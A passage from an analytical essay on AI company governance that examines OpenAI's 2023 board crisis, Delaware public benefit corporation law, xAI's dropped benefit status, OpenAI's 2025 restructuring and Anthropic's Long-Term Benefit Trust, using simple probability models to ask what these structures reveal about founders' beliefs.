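Microsoft greatly reduced how much money OpenAI's employees would lose by leaving. It estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, or $32 million per employee, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. In their letter, the employees claimed that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone (Fortune, 2023). Nadella later testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining a rival, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

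OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power and money. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion, and Fortune (2023) identified that cash as Microsoft's main source of leverage. Nadella, by contrast, could tell Microsoft's customers on the day of the dismissal that the company had "full access to everything we need". Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its 2019 investment had given it the right to approve certain major decisions, including any merger, so the directors would probably have needed its consent to merge with Anthropic.

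The directors also did little to win support. In the letter, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the staff complained that the directors had given them no written evidence and were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Nadella couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors either.

The directors could have stood by their decision and let the company collapse. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives argued that losing OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply was defensible, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But most of the staff would probably have kept building the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter because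 she feared that outcome, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella texted Altman that he objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him "too risky". Microsoft later pushed for an observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

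The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita concluded from the episode that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", as Board Agenda (2023) reported. OpenAI's governing documents constrained both, but no charter can make employees stay. By threatening to leave together, the employees gave Altman power that he did not have under those documents.

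### What the walkout means for the evidence

Founders who expect to win a fight with their own board give up less by creating it. In the threshold formula, a founder weighs the added safety (p·r·V) and the side benefit (b) against the cost (c). Now let q be the chance that the limit would hold if the founder fought it. Both the cost and the added safety shrink with q, but the side benefit doesn't, because recruits and the public judge the limit by its legal text. The founder accepts if

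p·q·r·V + b > q·c

so the threshold becomes

p* = (q·c − b) / (q·r·V)

With the same figures as before (c = 10, b = 4 and rV = 100), the threshold probability of catastrophe drops from 6% to 2% if the founder thinks the limit has a 50% chance of holding. If the founder puts that chance at 40% or below, they will accept the limit even if they see no danger. An outsider who reads only the legal documents will therefore overestimate how tightly the founders thought they were binding themselves and how worried they were.

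The relevant q is the one OpenAI's founders had in mind when they set up the structure, and the events of 2023 are only a rough guide to it. In early 2019 OpenAI had no popular product, no Microsoft investment and no planned share sale valuing it at $86 billion. The founders may have sincerely expected the board to prevail. The board's position weakened as the company succeeded, because staff had more to lose from a dispute and rivals had more reason to hire them. A founder who expected AI to become enormously valuable could perhaps have foreseen this.

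Employees could also strengthen a limit by threatening to leave if a founder broke it. Anthropic later gave its employees a formal vote in its charter, and that vote could strengthen or weaken a limit depending on whose side they take.

### Would a better board have won?

Many people blame the directors rather than the structure. Nadella called the episode "amateur city". WilmerHale found that the board had rushed, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever blamed the haste on the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the removal.

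On this view, the outcome is weak evidence of how a competent board would have done. Careful directors might have interviewed the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo, briefed Microsoft, given Murati more than a day to prepare, and published their reasons. If those reasons had convinced half the staff, Altman would have had much less leverage.

The directors handled the dismissal badly, but some of their mistakes came from their weak position. They worked in secret because they feared what Altman would do if he found out. A long inquiry would have given him time to rally the staff and Microsoft, or to push for different directors. They also relied on him for much of their information, and McCauley testified that the structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Even if the board had explained its decision better, OpenAI would still have lacked its own source of computing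 power. The episode is strong evidence that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive isn't enough to give a board control of a company, but a single botched attempt can't show that a well-prepared board would also have lost.

### Altman's resistance as evidence of his beliefs

Almost any chief executive would fight a dismissal, even one who feared AI, because they might think the company safer in their own hands. If 95% of chief executives who feared AI and 98% of those who didn't would resist, seeing one resist would lower a 50% chance that they feared AI to about 49%. Altman said that everything he had done was "in service of keeping this team and its mission together", which a chief executive could have said whether or not they feared AI.

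Sam Altman's agreement to join Microsoft is slightly more informative, because he was prepared to continue the work outside the structure he had helped design. But the offer was also his best bargaining tool, and he may have hoped never to take it up.

How Altman treated the board before November 2023 is better evidence of whether he wanted it to restrain him. A founder who sets up a board to check their own later judgement has good reason to keep it well informed, especially when they would rather not. If Toner, McCauley and Murati are right, Altman did the opposite. That would suggest he didn't accept the board's authority in practice, though he could still have feared AI and trusted himself with it more than he trusted the board.

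## How much does public benefit corporation status bind a company?

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status, which both Anthropic and OpenAI's business now have, changes what directors may consider when making decisions. It doesn't give anyone a power comparable to that of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could legally dismiss the chief executive but lost the dispute when it did so.

### What the Delaware statute requires

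Delaware first allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a company's charter must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction in a bad one, on people or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Promoting local painters would qualify as easily as protecting humanity. Section 363 bars nonprofits from merging with PBCs, so a charity can't become one that way.

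Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit, but it assigns no weights to them. Suppose directors think a launch would earn stockholders $1 billion and do $3 billion of harm to the public. They could refuse to launch, or decide that the product's other benefits justify going ahead, and a court would probably accept either decision.

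Delaware's public benefit corporation statute protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the three interests the statute requires them to balance, the failure isn't disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter makes it so. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

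Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report has to give the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The directors choose both the objectives and the standards. They don't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it, although the charter or bylaws can require both. *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law*, a 2020 memo from the law firm Goodwin, called Delaware the friendliest jurisdiction for companies that want to become PBCs.

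### Who can enforce the duty, and who can end it

Members of the public can't sue a PBC's directors for neglecting them. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct or its stated benefit affects that person. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

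Listing on a stock exchange greatly lowers this barrier for a very valuable company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock to sue while the company is private, but only $2 million once it is listed. A rich campaigner could afford that, but would generally have to own the stock before the decision they objected to, and would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was beyond all reason. Most other shareholders have little motive to sue.

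Shareholders can also help end the status. Until 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. An amendment signed that July lowered the threshold to a majority for both, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2020). Founders with 51% of the votes can now win a shareholder vote to drop the status on their own. Founders with 40% need about 17% of the remaining votes, down from about 44% under the old rule.

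A company's directors have to propose dropping PBC status before shareholders can vote on it. The status is therefore fairly secure if people committed to the mission elect most of the directors, as Anthropic's trustees are meant to, but insecure if a founder who has lost interest in the mission elects them.

### A bid far above the market price

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes its clearest legal difference when somebody tries to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, Ortutay (2026) gives an example from Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. Suppose that in 2022 Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square. Gadinis thinks they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.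 If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could have weighed the public's interests against the price.

Suppose the stock market values an AI company at $40 billion. One bidder offers $60 billion and plans to close the safety team. Another offers $50 billion and would keep the team.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation decide to sell control, the *Revlon* rule, from a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. They would have to take the $60 billion unless they doubted that the bidder could pay. They could decline to sell at all, an option Gadinis's example rather understates, but only if they honestly believed that stockholders would do better in the long run by keeping the company. That belief would be hard to defend if their own advisers valued the company at $45 billion.

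Directors of a PBC could accept the $50 billion bid or reject both bids for the public's sake. The statute would protect them equally if they accepted the $60 billion bid.

On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that *Revlon* doesn't bind PBC directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes it as the first ruling on these directors' duties. (Simmerman also helped to design Anthropic's Trust.) The company, MPower Financing, which lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims.

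The directors in this case had not sacrificed money to protect anybody. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the stockholders conceded the committee was independent and complained only that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal. They did not challenge how it had weighed the other interests. So the first directors to win under the statute's protection won a dispute between investors over money. A founder with no fear of AI might want PBC status just to make the board harder to sue, which is a side benefit in the sense used earlier.

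The protection has limits. The court left open whether judges should look more closely at how PBC directors balance the three interests in a sale. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) warns that the form is "not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered each interest. If directors refuse the $60 billion, their shareholders would miss out on $20 billion and could elect a board that would sell.

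### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk's AI company, xAI, took on a similar status and then dropped it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit's index of AI companies' safety practices, xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Unlike Anthropic's stated purpose, this doesn't mention AI.

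Nevada requires more of benefit corporations than Delaware does, at least on paper. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and publish a report on it.

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter to end its benefit corporation status and didn't announce the change. That November it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. xAI told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation, and did so again as late as May 2025. The change became public that August, after LASST, a nonprofit that brings legal cases about dangerous technology, found it in corporate filings.

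Outsiders took fifteen months to learn that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. A private company can hide a good deal, but if that status had been keeping the company from doing things it wanted to do, somebody would probably have noticed a change sooner.

xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, through a merger in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Civil rights and environmental groups had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centre near Memphis, according to Bode and Masnick in *Xai stories*. Even if xAI had kept its benefit corporation status, the people breathing that pollution would probably have had no claim of their own under it.

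Musk's stated fears about AI stayed roughly constant while xAI adopted public benefit corporation status and then dropped it, so the 2024 change should not be read as a sign that he had stopped worrying. At the 2026 trial he testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI was subject to that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Sounding worried helped him in the lawsuit, but he had been saying much the same since before OpenAI existed.

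### Glasses, insurance and software

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have shares on public markets or plan to list them, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Ortutay names three, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI: the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the business software maker Veeva Systems. The founders of these three companies presumably chose the form for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

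Veeva is the most useful of the three because it has been both an ordinary corporation and a PBC. It went public in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, by which time the law required only a majority vote. Ortutay reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it shifts power from them to the board. Veeva's shareholders accepted it anyway, so they probably didn't expect it to hurt them much.

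It is harder to tell whether the form changes how a company behaves. If PBCs treated their customers better than rival companies treated theirs, the reason might be that considerate founders are more likely to choose the form. Comparing Veeva before and after 2021 avoids that problem, but a growing software company changes in many ways over several years, and any of those changes could explain a difference. *Drakes Landing* concerned what directors are liable for, so it doesn't show whether they act differently.

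An eyewear company is unlikely to have to decide whether to withhold its best product because it might be catastrophic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

### Is the status evidence of what founders believe?

A founder gives up little by making a company a public benefit corporation. The directors can still put profit first after considering the alternatives, hardly anyone can sue them for doing so, and the holders of a majority of the votes can end the status. The founder also gets a respectable label and a board that is harder to sue.

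Suppose 80% of worried AI founders would adopt public benefit corporation status, and 50% of unworried ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so learning that a founder adopted it should raise a 50% estimate that the founder is worried to about 62%. The figure for unworried founders could be lower, since most companies don't adopt the form. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers as ordinary for-profit companies. But the examples of Warby Parker and Lemonade suggest that founders who adopt it mostly have some social purpose, or want customers to think so, which is very different from believing that AI could kill everyone.

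The statute's optional provisions would be better evidence of what founders believe. A founder who wanted to be bound could write a charter that treats a failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty, requires a public report every year, and makes an outside body certify the results. Each provision would burden the company, and a founder who wasn't worried about risk would have little reason to accept all three. A company can also add a stricter duty of its own, as OpenAI did in 2025. Delaware News (2025) quotes the state's attorney general as saying that OpenAI's new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". But OpenAI accepted that duty after a long negotiation with the attorney general, so it is better evidence of what the state wanted than of what OpenAI's founders believed.

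Defenders of the form can reply that permission matters a lot to directors whose investors would otherwise sue. Anthropic's founders wrote in the company's prospectus that they had held back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, *Berkeley Law professor*, 2026). Directors of an ordinary company would be unwise to put that in writing. Anthropic may also need the protection. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will spend its first years as a listed company burning billions of dollars and asking investors for patience.

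The reply is right about some decisions, but perhaps not about the delay. Gadinis also points out that Anthropic sells mainly to banks, insurers, drugmakers and other businesses that pay for trust and predictability. An ordinary board could therefore have defended the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, and the business judgment rule would probably have protected it. Permission matters most when directors can't make that argument, for instance if they want to sell to the lower bidder or permanently abandon a profitable model.

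Those are also the decisions that a founder who fears a catastrophe should care about most. PBC status gives such a founder something that an unworried founder doesn't need, which is why the likelihood ratio is above 1. But it helps only founders who expect to want to do the right thing when the time comes, because it doesn't stop them from giving in to temptation.

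## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring remove, and what did it keep?

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns but kept the business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The business became a PBC ten months later, but the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had objected to the first plan.

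### From the first plan to the final one

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review of the restructuring plan on 9 October 2024, after news of it got out but before OpenAI announced it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

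Under the December plan, the new company would have run OpenAI's whole business. The nonprofit would have hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that none of this work was explicitly connected to AI safety. The nonprofit would also have become a minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation, or 9% of the valuation it was then seeking from new investors.

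In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, describes nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" that led to several changes. OpenAI also made clear in May that it would remove the profit caps.

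The attorneys general spent the summer negotiating the details. Bonta's office and OpenAI reached a written agreement dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation.

| | Before (2019–2025) | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | Returns capped at a negotiated multiple, with the excess going to the nonprofit | None |
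| Nonprofit's economic share | About 2%, according to a 2023 press report, plus everything above the caps | About 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Microsoft's share | A capped share of profits | About 27%, uncapped |
| Power to appoint directors | The nonprofit's own board ran the business | The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors; shareholders can also remove some |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board | Still a committee of the nonprofit's board, with a contractual right of approval |
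| Directors' duties | To the nonprofit's mission | To balance three interests, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |
| AGI clause | Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, which the nonprofit would govern | Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the nonprofit has no special right to govern it |
| Altman's equity | None | None from the recapitalisation |

OpenAI's nonprofit used to manage the business. Now it appoints the directors who oversee the managers, and it can block some of their decisions. Not For Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade.

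Shareholders also gained the power to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match economic stakes and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. That would require Microsoft's support, because the other shareholders together hold only 47%. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. This power is therefore fairly weak for now, but it will get stronger if new share issues shrink the nonprofit's stake.

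### Stopping a release

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over dangerous models. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release that meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

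The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the new structure. These rights address one of the old board's complaints in 2023, that Altman controlled what the directors knew. They don't fully solve the problem, because the company's managers still write most of what its board reads.

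The scope of the committee's approval right is unclear. It depends partly on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. More than a year later, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still hadn't published the resolution. The coalition also doubted that part-time directors could check a company with thousands of employees unless they had full-time staff of their own.

If the company ignored an order to halt a release, the nonprofit could enforce the contract. If the committee were too timid to give the order, only the attorneys general would be well placed to act, by arguing that its members had breached their duties to the charity. That would probably be hard to prove against directors who had read the test results and honestly disagreed that a halt was needed.

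### Mission first, on some questions

The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose a launch would bring in $5 billion, but the directors think it carries a small chance of serious harm. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the money against the harm, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the stockholders' interest in that money.

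This duty is much stricter than the one PBC law imposes, but directors could still get around it by arguing that the revenue would pay for safety research and therefore serves the mission, or by deciding that a question isn't about safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example, where a company might profit by opposing a law that would make its models safer.

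The rule is part of the company's charter, so shareholders could sue over a breach, though most of them would gain from the breach. The nonprofit could remove the directors responsible. Bonta could also go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. Ending the agreement requires written consent from both parties.

The attorneys general also had the company adopt OpenAI's 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a trustworthy rival that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to a *Financial Times* article that Not For Private Gain quotes. The coalition welcomed the concession but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The California agreement identifies the Charter by its web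 address and requires the company to publish it, but includes nothing about whether OpenAI may revise it.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the new structure began, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also on the company's board. A director could therefore approve a risky launch as a member of the company's board and then, as a member of the nonprofit's board, have to decide whether the people who approved it should keep their jobs.

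The attorneys general accepted this overlap with some conditions. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, although the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer teach it, even though the compliance officer works for the company that the directors may need to overrule.

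Another condition required OpenAI to have a second nonprofit director from outside the company's board within one year. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about a month before the deadline.

If the shared directors came to care mainly about the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them would matter little. Not For Private Gain suggests that this power would then mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. This fits the *Financial Times* report from February 2025, since a way to defeat Musk's takeover bid would be useful to executives whatever they thought about AI risk.

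### Twenty-one days' notice

The nonprofit has to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't start until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires. The nonprofit also has to give notice before materially changing the safety committee's authority, but with no set number of days.

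An attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop a sale, because the right to notice doesn't include a veto, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case against one of the richest companies in the world. But the notice requirement would make secrecy much harder for OpenAI than it was for xAI, which dropped its benefit corporation status without telling anyone.

The attorneys general will also get regular information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't require of a PBC.

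The clause about headquarters has no obvious connection with catastrophic risk. The opening paragraphs of the California agreement mention thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. Bonta had reasons to want OpenAI to stay and prosper as well as reasons to restrain it, and these competing reasons may affect how hard a future attorney general presses the company.

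### Did the charity get a fair deal?

Taylor claims that the recapitalisation preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He has a case if the test is how many directors a mission-focused body appoints, since OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all of the company's directors and Anthropic's Trust appoints a majority of Anthropic's. But that number matters less when the nonprofit's directors mostly appoint themselves to the company's board.

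Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It especially regretted that the nonprofit had lost the right to govern AGI, since OpenAI had created its business in 2019 to pay for that. It acknowledged that such a right might be hard to combine with a stock market listing.

Zvi Mowshowitz's charge was harsher and mostly about money. In an essay, he called the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history, arguing that the nonprofit was giving up its claim to everything above the profit caps. The nonprofit's $130 billion stake implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Whether the stake was fair compensation depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

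Let K be the most that investors and staff could have received under the caps, and T the total that the company eventually pays out. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small direct stake, it would have received T − K under the old rules once payouts passed K, and nothing before that. It now receives 0.26T. The two amounts are equal when

T = K / 0.74

If K was $500 billion, the nonprofit is better off under the new rules only if total payouts are below about $676 billion.

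Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI will pay out $300 billion and a 10% chance that it will pay out $5 trillion. The nonprofit's old claim would have been worth nothing in the first case and $4.5 trillion in the second, or $450 billion on average. Its new stake would be worth $78 billion or $1.3 trillion, or about $200 billion on average. The new stake is therefore worth more in the likelier case, but its expected value is less than half that of the old claim. This is roughly why someone who expects AI to transform the economy can see the restructuring as theft, while someone who expects OpenAI to become a large software company sees it as a generous settlement.

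The figure for K is invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its caps. It also hasn't disclosed how many extra shares the nonprofit will get from its warrant, which pays out only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. To make up the difference in the example, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's share in the good case from 26% to about 76%, which seems unlikely.

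The warrant could also affect safety decisions. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of nearly 17% a year, so the nonprofit would lose a great deal if the shares reached the target a year late. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models. The old arrangement had a similar problem, because the nonprofit would have owned all profits above the caps, but that arrangement had no deadline.

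### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had been suing OpenAI since 2024, and the agreements with the attorneys general didn't end his case. By the trial, he had narrowed it to two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, the end of OpenAI's for-profit status, and Altman's removal from the board.

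On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* reported that they took less than two hours. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. OpenAI's victory therefore shows very little about whether its leaders kept their promises. The emails and private notes the lawsuit made public are much better evidence of what those leaders believed.

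Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal later that month. In July he won an order that could revive his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift and Wilts (2026) noted in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the judge was sceptical of the antitrust claims. Those claims concern competition, so even winning them would defend the charity only indirectly.

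### The planned listing

In June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It said in a statement reported by ABC News that it hadn't decided when to list and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *The New York Times* reported that advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. Altman called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder. At that point OpenAI had not met with potential investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

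Shortly before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Altman told employees that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, he added that progress on AI systems that improve themselves might be a reason to stay private for longer. He also had ordinary commercial reasons to wait, since OpenAI was burning cash and Anthropic's growth looked stronger.

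Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit appoints directors through a special class of shares, Class N, and the company can't let other shareholders vote in director elections without the nonprofit's written approval. But selling new shares would reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake. If the stake fell to 20%, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of 83% of the other shares, down from 90%. The nonprofit's board could also give up the Class N shares, and most of its members would also be running the listed company and have its share price to consider.

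### Whose decision was it?

OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control, gave safety priority over profit and left a committee with the power to stop a release. Two state officials made most of this a condition of letting the restructuring go ahead. If the founders had done it all freely, it would be fairly good evidence that they were worried about AI.

Suppose 95% of worried executives and 95% of unworried ones would have accepted these terms to complete the recapitalisation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an observer should learn nothing about executives' beliefs from their acceptance. The true figures may differ slightly, since an unworried executive might have fought harder in court, but with so much investment at stake, both kinds would probably have settled.

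The December 2024 plan is better evidence because OpenAI's leaders proposed it themselves. If 40% of worried leaders and 60% of unworried ones would have proposed ending the nonprofit's control, the proposal should lower the estimated probability that they were worried from 50% to 40%. It shouldn't fall much further, because after November 2023 a worried executive could sincerely have concluded that a nonprofit board able to destroy the company over a weekend was itself a danger. The leaders of 2024 also differed somewhat from the founders of 2015. Altman and Brockman were still there, but Musk and Sutskever had left, and outsiders held most of the board seats.

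The safety committee is a partial exception. The board's resolution on the committee's powers is dated more than three weeks before Jennings began her review, so the attorneys general don't seem to have created those powers. They did insist that the committee stay with the nonprofit, which would have had no role in safety under the December plan.

A limit that a regulator demanded may be worth more to the public than one that a founder volunteered. OpenAI came up with the profit cap itself and was able to negotiate its removal, but it now needs California's consent to end the agreement of October 2025. The agreement's terms therefore count for a good deal in judging whether the company is safe, but they are almost no evidence of what Altman believes.

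OpenAI's actions beyond the required minimum are more revealing. There is no well-known case of the committee halting a release, but it may have forced changes privately, since the attorneys general didn't require it to publish its decisions. The appointment of Christiano is the clearest use of discretion so far. The attorneys general required a second director who wasn't on the company's board, but not one who had spent years working on AI safety.

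## How did Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work before the company went public?

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a regulator requiring it, whereas OpenAI kept most of its limits in 2025 under pressure from two attorneys general. They wrote the first version, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the 2021 documents for the company's Series A, its first large sale of shares to investors. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the founders had two years to look for trustees and have lawyers check the plan for weaknesses. They put the finished version into the company's charter in 2023 and explained it publicly that September, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

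### A shareholder with nothing to gain

The Trust's five trustees could use its Class T stock to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, but they didn't vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks and to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if that meant not being first to market.

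The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that Class T stock carried a very small financial claim. Anthropic's 2026 registration statement describes the stock as having no economic rights.

The Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could go to court if the trustees misbehave. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else to enforce the trust. Anthropic's agreement gave that right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The Trust's purpose is the same as the company's, so the trustees have to see that Anthropic combines profit with the safe development of AI.

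Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

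The trustees could ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It also had to notify the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. For a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, they got five days' notice. The trustees could not veto these steps, so if they objected, they would have had to act through the directors they had elected.

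### From one director to a majority

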